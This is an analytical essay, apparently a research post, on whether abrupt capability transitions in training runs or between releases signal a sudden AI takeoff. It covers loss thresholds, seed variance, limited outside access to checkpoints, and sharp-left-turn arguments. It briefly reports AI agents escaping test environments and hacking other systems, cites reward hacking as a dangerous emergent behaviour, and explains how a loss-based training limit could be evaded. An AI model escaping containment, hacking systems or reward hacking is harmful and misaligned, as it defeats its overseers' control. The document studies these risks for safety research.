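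Performance improves gradually once a model's loss falls below the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found. A model that finishes just below 2.2 is barely better than chance, so the size of the difference between two releases depends on how far past the threshold the second one gets. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

Later work has upheld the shared curve for models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that such models had closely matched losses on test questions when their training losses were equal. Model size and optimiser settings made little or no difference, and even switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, had only a slight effect. Changing the training data moved the whole curve. Mixture-of-experts models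 are an exception, as *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa et al., 2025) found that they can have the same loss but differ in reasoning performance.

There is less evidence for the threshold itself, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the test questions rather than when accuracy rises above chance. In a toy task from *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes changed abruptly in the same way at about the same loss, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach that point. Results on real benchmarks are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the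 trend completely. Thresholds could explain some of this irregularity, but probably not all of it.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Companies usually can't afford to repeat a frontier training run, so each model generation is a sample of one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much the result of a single run depends on luck. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size.

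At many model sizes, runs either learned to add longer numbers or largely failed, with few in between. The smallest models always failed, but some runs succeeded once models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped at a larger size, when successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

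Suppose a training run has a 30% chance of learning some skill in one generation and a 70% chance in the next. The chance that the old model lacks the skill and the new one has it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. There is also a 9% chance that the old model has the skill and the new one lacks it. With 100 independent skills like this, the old model would have about 30 and the new one about 70, give or take five each. Random variation between runs can therefore make a single ability jump between releases, but it mostly averages out in a broad index.

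Zhao and colleagues ran a test closer to real models using Qwen2.5, an open language model. They replaced some of the weights near its output with random ones, then continued training it on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them reached roughly 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already reached that level consistently with 10%.

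The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The split is good evidence that seeds can matter for an ability near the limit of what a model can learn, but weaker evidence about frontier models, because the 80 copies shared almost all of their pretraining.

Other recent work suggests that training is stable across seeds. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) interprets another study from that year as showing that pretraining is surprisingly insensitive to the starting weights and the order of the data. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time whatever the seed. These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' because, in the Qwen experiment, the exam results split into groups but the ordinary language-modelling loss did not. The choice of checkpoint may also add some random variation, since OLMo3's results on some tests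 swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints.

### Ten correct steps in a row

Scoring can make progress look sudden between generations, just as it can within a run. Suppose an answer needs ten steps, all of them must be right, and errors are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p^10. Four generations that each improve per-step accuracy by five points would score as follows:

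| Accuracy per step | Correct answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | |
| 0.85 | 20% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 25 |

The gains nearly triple although the underlying improvement is constant. Instead scoring the same models by the negative logarithm of the chance of a correct answer gives 2.23, 1.63, 1.05 and 0.51, which fall in almost equal steps.

The best-known evidence is a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. As *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes, they tested models on adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose abruptly when they gave credit only for perfect answers, but performance improved much more gradually when they counted the wrong characters.

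Recent work supports this explanation for some jumps but not others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier studies that better metrics can reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it. The seed experiments and the threshold at a loss of 2.2 are clear examples of the irregularity that remains. The threshold still appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer.

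A steep rise can also be entirely predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

With α = 0.3, a model that scores 5% would score 22% with ten times the compute and 47% with a hundred times. Anyone who knew the formula would have expected this rise, so it isn't a generation jump, even though it looks like a breakthrough. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points over twelve benchmarks. They excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, so their success is little evidence about whether anyone can predict when an ability will first appear.

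### Jumps with no counterpart in an earlier run

A new model can also have an ability that its predecessor would not have gained from more of the same training. Developers can change the data, the algorithms, the reinforcement learning or the amount of computation the model uses to answer.

The evidence is clearest for new data as a cause of differences between models. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the training text changed how loss related to test results, so two generations with the same loss can perform differently if they learned from different text. In the Qwen experiment, a model of fixed size went from mostly failing to answer in the right format to consistently succeeding when the share of exam questions in its training data rose from 5% to over 20%. *Physics of Language Models* recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, because skills such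 as combining two statements can be hard to teach afterwards. A developer who followed this advice might get a jump in ability that the previous model's checkpoints showed no sign of.

Better algorithms mostly let a model reach a lower loss with the same compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to explain why architectures that can express more kinds of computation reach this lower loss. Such a model may cross a loss threshold that its predecessor never reached with equal compute. Tuning training settings more carefully can have a similar effect, but probably a smaller one in large models. Lourie and colleagues tried many random settings and found that the share that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

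Abrupt changes may well happen between checkpoints during reinforcement learning, but a predecessor trained without this stage has no corresponding checkpoints for comparison. The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 are the obvious example, though some of that year's acceleration came before them. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches a model to catch and correct half of its mistakes. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time on the first try, its success rate on ten-step problems rises from 11% to 35%, even though its first-try accuracy hasn't changed. But reinforcement learning does not make up for every weakness in pretraining. In Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation during use removed the differences in reasoning that came from the models' design.

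Using more computation when running a model can improve its results without changing its weights. If a model solves a problem 11% of the time and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 68%. This matches the gain from raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96, provided something can pick out the right answer, as automatic tests often can for code. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming tasks rose predictably with the number of attempts, and faster for models with more training compute.

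These causes multiply one another's effects. Suppose a model gets 80% of steps right and solves 11% of ten-step problems. Better data raises its accuracy to 85% per step and its success rate on these problems to 20%. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to correct half of its remaining mistakes, which raises the success rate to 46%. Allowing three independent attempts at each problem, with a reliable way to check the answers, raises it to 84%. If a company introduced all three changes in one release, the success rate would rise from 11% to 84% without any abrupt transition in either model's training.

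## Who can observe training transitions and who sees only releases

Most of what researchers know about abrupt changes within training runs comes from small models and from open models whose developers publish checkpoints. Frontier companies keep their checkpoints private, so outsiders who want to know whether an ability appeared suddenly during a run depend on what the company shares, usually just the finished model.

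### Developers

The company that trains a model has the loss at every step, every checkpoint it saved, the training data and the order in which the model saw them. Its staff can test for an ability weeks or months before customers hear of the model. They can still miss a transition, because total loss hides most of them. To catch one, staff have to test for the right ability, and they have to test often. If a change lasts w training steps and they test one checkpoint every s steps, with s larger than w, the chance of catching the change in progress is

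chance = w ÷ s

If a change lasts 1,000 steps and staff test the model every 10,000, there is a 10% chance that a test falls during the change. Otherwise, staff can't tell from their tests how abruptly the ability appeared. But if engineers saved more checkpoints between tests, staff can load and test those to find out, even after the run has ended.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep all this private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed one loss figure for each of a series of the company's models and acknowledged that even this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Checkpoints would reveal far more, since anyone who has one can run the model.

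### Outside evaluators

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best-documented case of outside access. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who reviewed benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. As Lorica points out, METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it probably had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for some of those models.

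The access let METR plot models that outsiders could not have plotted without it. Those models are the main reason to think Anthropic's roughly 1.9-fold acceleration was more than a single jump.

dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", have the same dates as public models, and takes them to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. If dprkay is right, this is the closest the public has come to observing a recent Anthropic training run. But two checkpoints are not enough to tell whether the model improved steadily between them or all at once.

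METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described the speedup of its research from AI as substantial but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

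METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public report's wording suggests they were comfortably below it, so people who read only that report would have had little reason to suspect otherwise.

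Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In return, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

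Readers can therefore see roughly where the missing evidence mattered, but they can't check the reasoning. This is a serious limitation because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might well have read it differently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted version contained loss figures for Anthropic's models. Anthropic published its own loss curve a few days later.

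In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track three quantities: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these quantities would reveal a transition within a training run, but evaluators might still see one if the internal teams have access to checkpoints and share that access.

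### Regulators and auditors

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. Governments can demand more, but as of December 2026 most of their arrangements for doing so were new or had not started.

The U.S. federal arrangement is voluntary. On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on AI safety. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help with the accord's standards. If the companies agreed,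 auditors might be able to check loss figures, which outsiders must now take on trust.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, itself or through independent experts, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 92's wording may be broad enough for the Commission to request checkpoints. Ordinary API access would reveal nothing about the training run.

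It is less clear what the Commission can demand before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models after AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may have no power to inspect a training run until the model is nearly on sale.

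Among the state laws, only California's SB 53 was already in force. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It also protects whistleblowers, which could matter because only employees routinely see a training run in progress. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but these don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because frameworks and incident reports cover a company's procedures and accidents, a regulator who read all of them still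 might not learn whether an ability had appeared abruptly in training.

### Academics with open checkpoints

Academics often see more of a training run than regulators do, but the models they study are weaker. For example, Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete skills in the Pythia models. EleutherAI, the research group that trained them, published 154 checkpoints of each model: the starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

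The closely spaced early checkpoints let researchers examine the model shortly before induction heads are predicted to form. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and for those settings Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 820 million tokens, or around step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. If EleutherAI had saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the first trained one would already have been past that point.

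Later in training, the gaps between checkpoints can be wide compared with the changes. The OLMo3 checkpoints that Wen and colleagues studied were about 20 billion tokens apart, which revealed mode-hopping but was too far apart to time each hop. Because OLMo3's developers also published the training data, Wen's team could continue training on chosen stretches of it to look for the cause. Only the developer could run that experiment on a closed model.

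Academic research on open models can reveal a transition in a frontier model only if a weaker open model goes through the same one. That is a reasonable assumption for induction heads, which form in models of very different sizes. When an ability first appears in a frontier model, academics have to wait until an open model acquires it, and even then the developer may publish only the finished weights.

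Outsiders can measure a model's loss themselves even if they have only the finished weights. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A base model is the network after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The study left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on the available machine, so hardware can limit what outsiders measure even when a company publishes the weights.

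### One loss figure per model

The public sees release dates, prices, benchmark scores and whatever else companies choose to publish. Customers often can't tell whether two products come from the same pretraining run. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, but the company keeps secret how they are related. The piece offers a best guess at the family tree.

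OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 gave outsiders much more information. It reports the loss of the base models behind 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that this loss matters because a good predictor is also a good compressor, and that most other methods in AI harness the intelligence that comes from training one. An ideal compression program that uses a model's predictions needs exactly loss ÷ ln 2 bits per token, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

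overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The other two columns follow from them.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

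Small differences in per-token loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times (e^15) as much probability as a model with a loss of 0.91.

The series has one point for each model, so it doesn't show how the loss fell during any of the runs. If the loss of one of these models had dropped steeply mid-training, its point on the chart could be in the same place. Outsiders therefore still can't see within-training transitions in frontier models, even though the chart plots the same quantity that engineers watch during a run.

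OpenAI's chart also has a limitation in its horizontal axis, which shows the date of release or evaluation, so readers can't tell how much of each improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the disclosure but would like the same plot with training compute on that axis.

OpenAI published the figures in support of a policy. Pachocki wants companies to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The proposal requires some idea of which abilities appear at which loss, and people have a poor record of predicting this. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would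 appear at which point on it.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on it. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

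The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

OpenAI may have postponed its pretraining improvements. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. In between, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If a hypothetical company's research allowed it to lower its loss by 0.05 every year, but it kept the same base model for three years and applied all the improvements in the fourth, its published loss would stay flat and then fall by 0.20 in one year, even though its research never sped up. In the fifth year, the loss would fall by 0.05 again.

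There is some evidence for a delay like this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that they share a base model or use very similar ones. Several releases built on one base model are enough to produce a flat stretch in a series. GPT-4.5 had also reached a loss of 0.876 by February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to base models with a higher loss, so part of the fall in 2026 only reversed that increase.

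But a delay probably doesn't explain the whole break. Measuring from GPT-4.5 excludes the progress that made up for the delay, and the loss still fell from 0.876 to 0.76 in at most 21 months. That is at least 0.066 a year, three times the earlier rate. If the break was a catch-up, the loss should return to a slower decline, so new base models over the next year should help to settle the question.

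The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, is concerned about this, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but doesn't rule it out. A small test set makes each figure less precise, so a difference of 0.002 between two models may mean nothing. That imprecision is much less likely to produce a fall of 0.15, especially as OpenAI tested every model on the same code.

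A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and another into 270. If two models compress the file equally well, to a total loss of 270, the model using the first tokenizer has a loss of 0.90 per token and the model using the second has 1.00. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some of the improvement in 2024, making the early part of the series look flatter and the later fall more abrupt. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change.

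Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code. If newer models train on a larger share of code, their loss on code will fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested this by measuring the loss of the 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures agreed closely, and the study's main result was the same with each. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have changed its mix of data more sharply than the open developers did.

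Anthropic's curve is probably better evidence that the break isn't specific to OpenAI's test. According to METR's reading of it in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, possibly in part because Anthropic's loss was already declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits the idea that OpenAI had some catching up to do. The two companies used different test data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the levels.

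### Equal loss, unequal ability

If pretraining sped up several-fold in early 2026, one might expect capability scores to have started rising faster at about the same time. There is no break at that point in Epoch's index or in MCI, the capability index that METR introduced with Kinniment and colleagues' evaluations of public models.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how good their base model is and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, as when they reason through a problem before answering. Both indices let models write at length, so improving either one raises the score. The balance between these two kinds of improvement has shifted over time at OpenAI.

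Suppose that in one year better use of output tokens adds 12 points to an index and lower loss adds 2, and that in the next year they add 4 and 10. The index rises by 14 points both times and stays on a straight line, even though the contribution from lower loss has become five times as large. A weakness of this explanation is that one source of progress has to slow down by about as much as the other speeds up. That could happen if a company moves staff and compute from one to the other, but METR presents the idea only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

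The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024, when capability scores began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's evidence for that acceleration comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

Kaplan made this mismatch central to Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on AECI:

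| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart, which is about 1.6 years of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

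These comparisons are strong evidence that loss alone can't identify a generation jump. They don't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score similarly, because that finding came from checkpoints of models trained on the same data, without large-scale reinforcement learning. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

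Another drawback of basing a limit on loss is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test, according to oaoage's report of Anthropic's reply. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable the model is. A smaller change would be enough to evade a limit. If a model reserved 10% of its probability for a token that never occurs, its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That would hide almost all of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, and the company could reverse the change immediately by ignoring the extra token.

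Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also warns that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among the 19 open models, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models. If frontier companies are similar, freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period without a limit, and a company that could no longer improve its base model would put more of its researchers and compute into everything else.

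## Which kind of jump is evidence about takeoff speed

An observation is evidence about takeoff only if it is more likely before one kind of takeoff than before another. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if takeoff will be sudden ÷ chance of it if takeoff will be gradual)

In a sudden takeoff, as defined here, AI skips roughly human ability or passes through it within weeks; in a gradual one, it takes at least a year to pass through. Suppose a forecaster gives a sudden takeoff a 30% chance. An observation five times as likely before a sudden takeoff as before a gradual one raises that to 68%, while one only 1.1 times as likely raises it to 32%. Induction heads are close to the 1.1 case, because ordinary transformers with two or more layers would form them before either kind of takeoff. Any further value they have as evidence comes from the possibility that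 a dangerous ability might arise in the same way.

### From abrupt learning to sudden takeoff

The argument from training runs has four steps:

1. Neural networks sometimes reorganise abruptly during training.
2. General reasoning or strategic planning could arise from such a reorganisation.
3. A model that gained either would soon become far more capable at almost everything.
4. One training run could therefore begin with a harmless model and end with a dangerous one, with almost no time in between.

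The first step is well supported. Olsson and colleagues raised a version of the second in their paper on induction heads, where they warned that dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the second and third steps in a very strong form. It treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, just as a programming language either can or can't express every possible computation. The essay allows that a network might build the mechanism for general reasoning before that mechanism controls much of its behaviour, since humans with modern-sized brains were hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. But it warns that in AI the delay could shrink to a few training steps within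 one run, because today's networks already have far more computing power and knowledge than the mechanism would need.

The fear that a model could train for a long time without a part that would make a huge difference is hard to reconcile with how gradient descent works. In the three-number model of induction heads, each number starts growing about 90 times as fast if the other two are already in place. So when a missing part would make a huge difference, the loss falls steeply as soon as that part begins to form, and training shouldn't leave it missing for long.

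The two obvious exceptions are when the training task doesn't reward the part and when the network can't represent it. In both cases, the jump would come when developers changed their methods, for example by adding a new kind of reinforcement learning. The essay itself suggests that making AI pursue goals well may take an invention on the scale of the transformer. If so, the most dangerous time would be the start of a new kind of training, and the earlier model's checkpoints would show little sign of the jump.

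The essay also claims that systems short of general intelligence can't contribute much to research. This is hard to reconcile with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Either current models already have the general mechanism, in which case they gained it without overpowering anyone, or models without it can do valuable research. A defender could reply that current models have a weak form of the mechanism, which the essay warns people might fail to recognise. That is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to test.

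### Smooth log-probabilities and the induction bump

Alignment researchers use "sharp left turn" for a sudden leap in an AI's general abilities that its training in good behaviour fails to keep up with. One debate about whether anyone could predict such a leap centred on seven tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Accuracy on these tasks rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-probability of the correct answer rose smoothly with size.

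A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.6%, 3%, 15% and 75% to the right answer, and each assigns 20% to the most likely wrong answer. The logarithm of the right answer's probability rises in equal steps, from −5.1 to −3.5, −1.9 and −0.3. But if each model gives its most likely answer, the first three are wrong and the fourth is right.

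Gradualists inferred that the models had changed gradually and that the scoring method had produced the jump. They argued that when accuracy and log-probability both improve on the same questions, the two improvements probably have the same cause, so forecasters should follow the measure that changes more smoothly.

Critics answered that you can't tell from a smooth curve and an abrupt one which reflects the network's internal workings. They pointed to the induction bump, where a major internal reorganisation barely shows in the total loss. A smooth curve elsewhere could therefore hide another reorganisation.

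The gradualists had a good reply to this example. The induction bump is small in total loss, but accuracy and log-probability improve abruptly together wherever induction matters. On the seven BIG-bench tasks, log-probability rose smoothly on the same questions where accuracy jumped, so a hidden change like the induction bump is unlikely to explain the jumps in accuracy.

The two sides were also measuring progress along different axes. The BIG-bench curves compare finished models of different sizes, while the induction bump appears during a single training run. Models of every size can acquire a skill abruptly during training, with each larger model using it somewhat better than the last. Smooth progress across sizes is therefore weak evidence about what happens between checkpoints in a single run.

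A second criticism, harder to answer, was that the gradualists had shown smooth log-probabilities only for the tasks on which accuracy jumped, not for those on which it stayed flat. If log-probability rises smoothly on both, a forecaster can't use it to tell which tasks are about to jump. The log-probability of the right answer can also rise without the model beginning to prefer that answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose with scale, and they separated only at a little over 10^22 training operations.

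The gradualists conceded that nobody had yet used the smooth curves to predict when a jump would come. They proposed a test in which forecasters would see only the small models' results and predict the large models' results. Krajewski and colleagues' later forecasts come fairly close to this test, but they left out the runs that scored near chance, which matter most here.

Even a flat curve may be misleading. On Web of Lies, another BIG-bench task, Google's PaLM models scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing, at every size. When researchers prompted the same models to reason step by step, accuracy rose with size from about 45% to about 100%. The larger models had an ability that the original test missed.

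The gradualists probably have the better explanation of these seven tasks, but it doesn't extend easily to abilities that nobody knows how to measure in advance. One critic imagined estimating the log-probability that a chimpanzee would invent algebra. The figure would be close to minus infinity, even though chimpanzees' close relatives, humans, did invent it.

### Whether a narrow change can unlock broad ability

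The known transitions are a poor basis for the third step of the argument. The broad ones happen early, in weak models, and the later ones affect particular skills. Olsson and colleagues note that even learning arithmetic would make only a tiny difference to a model's loss curve. Many small changes spread over a run add up to a smooth curve, so a broad ability that draws on thousands of skills should normally improve gradually.

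The exception is an ability that depends on every one of its parts. Suppose a long project needs five skills, and a model has four of them at 95% reliability and the fifth at 5%. If the project succeeds only when all five work and their failures are independent, its chance of success is

0.95^4 × 0.05 ≈ 4%

If a transition then raises the fifth skill to 95%, the chance rises to 77%. So a narrow transition supports a conclusion about a broader ability when the narrow skill was the only thing limiting that ability.

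This would produce a sudden takeoff only if the same missing skill held back most of the abilities that matter. Long-term memory and the ability to notice mistakes are plausible candidates. But developers know about such weaknesses and work on them directly, and partial solutions are useful. An unidentified bottleneck would be more dangerous, though it's hard to say how likely one is.

People who expect a shared bottleneck often cite human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, notes that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. They differ in gross anatomy mainly in size, with human brains three or four times larger, yet only humans have reached the moon. The essay suggests that several abilities may each have had to become good enough before the whole system worked.

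Gradualists usually answer that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so it may have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge. AI developers constantly look for useful changes and would find such gains one by one. A commenter on *continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that if no simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, then the transition really was sharp, and we should expect larger neural networks to go through one too. The dispute then depends on whether such simple changes were available, which nobody can answer with much confidence.

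Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison fails for a different reason. The animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning during their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. The next generation starts over from an inherited starting point that evolution has changed only slightly. Once humans could pass on much of what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate across generations. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the apparent leap to retaining what was learned, rather than to a sudden improvement in the learning process. AI training doesn't discard nearly everything learned after each small change to the weights, so it can't make a comparable gain by starting to retain it.

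This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence about a single training run, but it is weaker against a leap that begins after training. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with basically the same brains, because each generation built on the last one's discoveries. AI systems that kept learning and shared what they learned could similarly improve without another training run. Human brains also grew gradually over many generations, so even a sympathetic reading of the evidence suggests a threshold somewhere in a series of models, not necessarily an abrupt transition during any one model's training.

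The capability level at which a broad transition first happens also matters. *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that a first transition near human-level ability would be especially dangerous, because researchers would have had no chance to study one in weaker systems or to use powerful AI research tools. Induction heads are reassuring in this respect because they also form in tiny models, but they are no guide to an ability that appears only in models near the frontier.

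### Twelve minutes of training

Transitions are extremely brief in calendar time. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed over a window of 2.5 billion tokens. Assume a frontier company trains on 30 trillion tokens at a steady pace for 100 days, or 144,000 minutes:

2.5 billion ÷ 30 trillion × 144,000 minutes = 12 minutes

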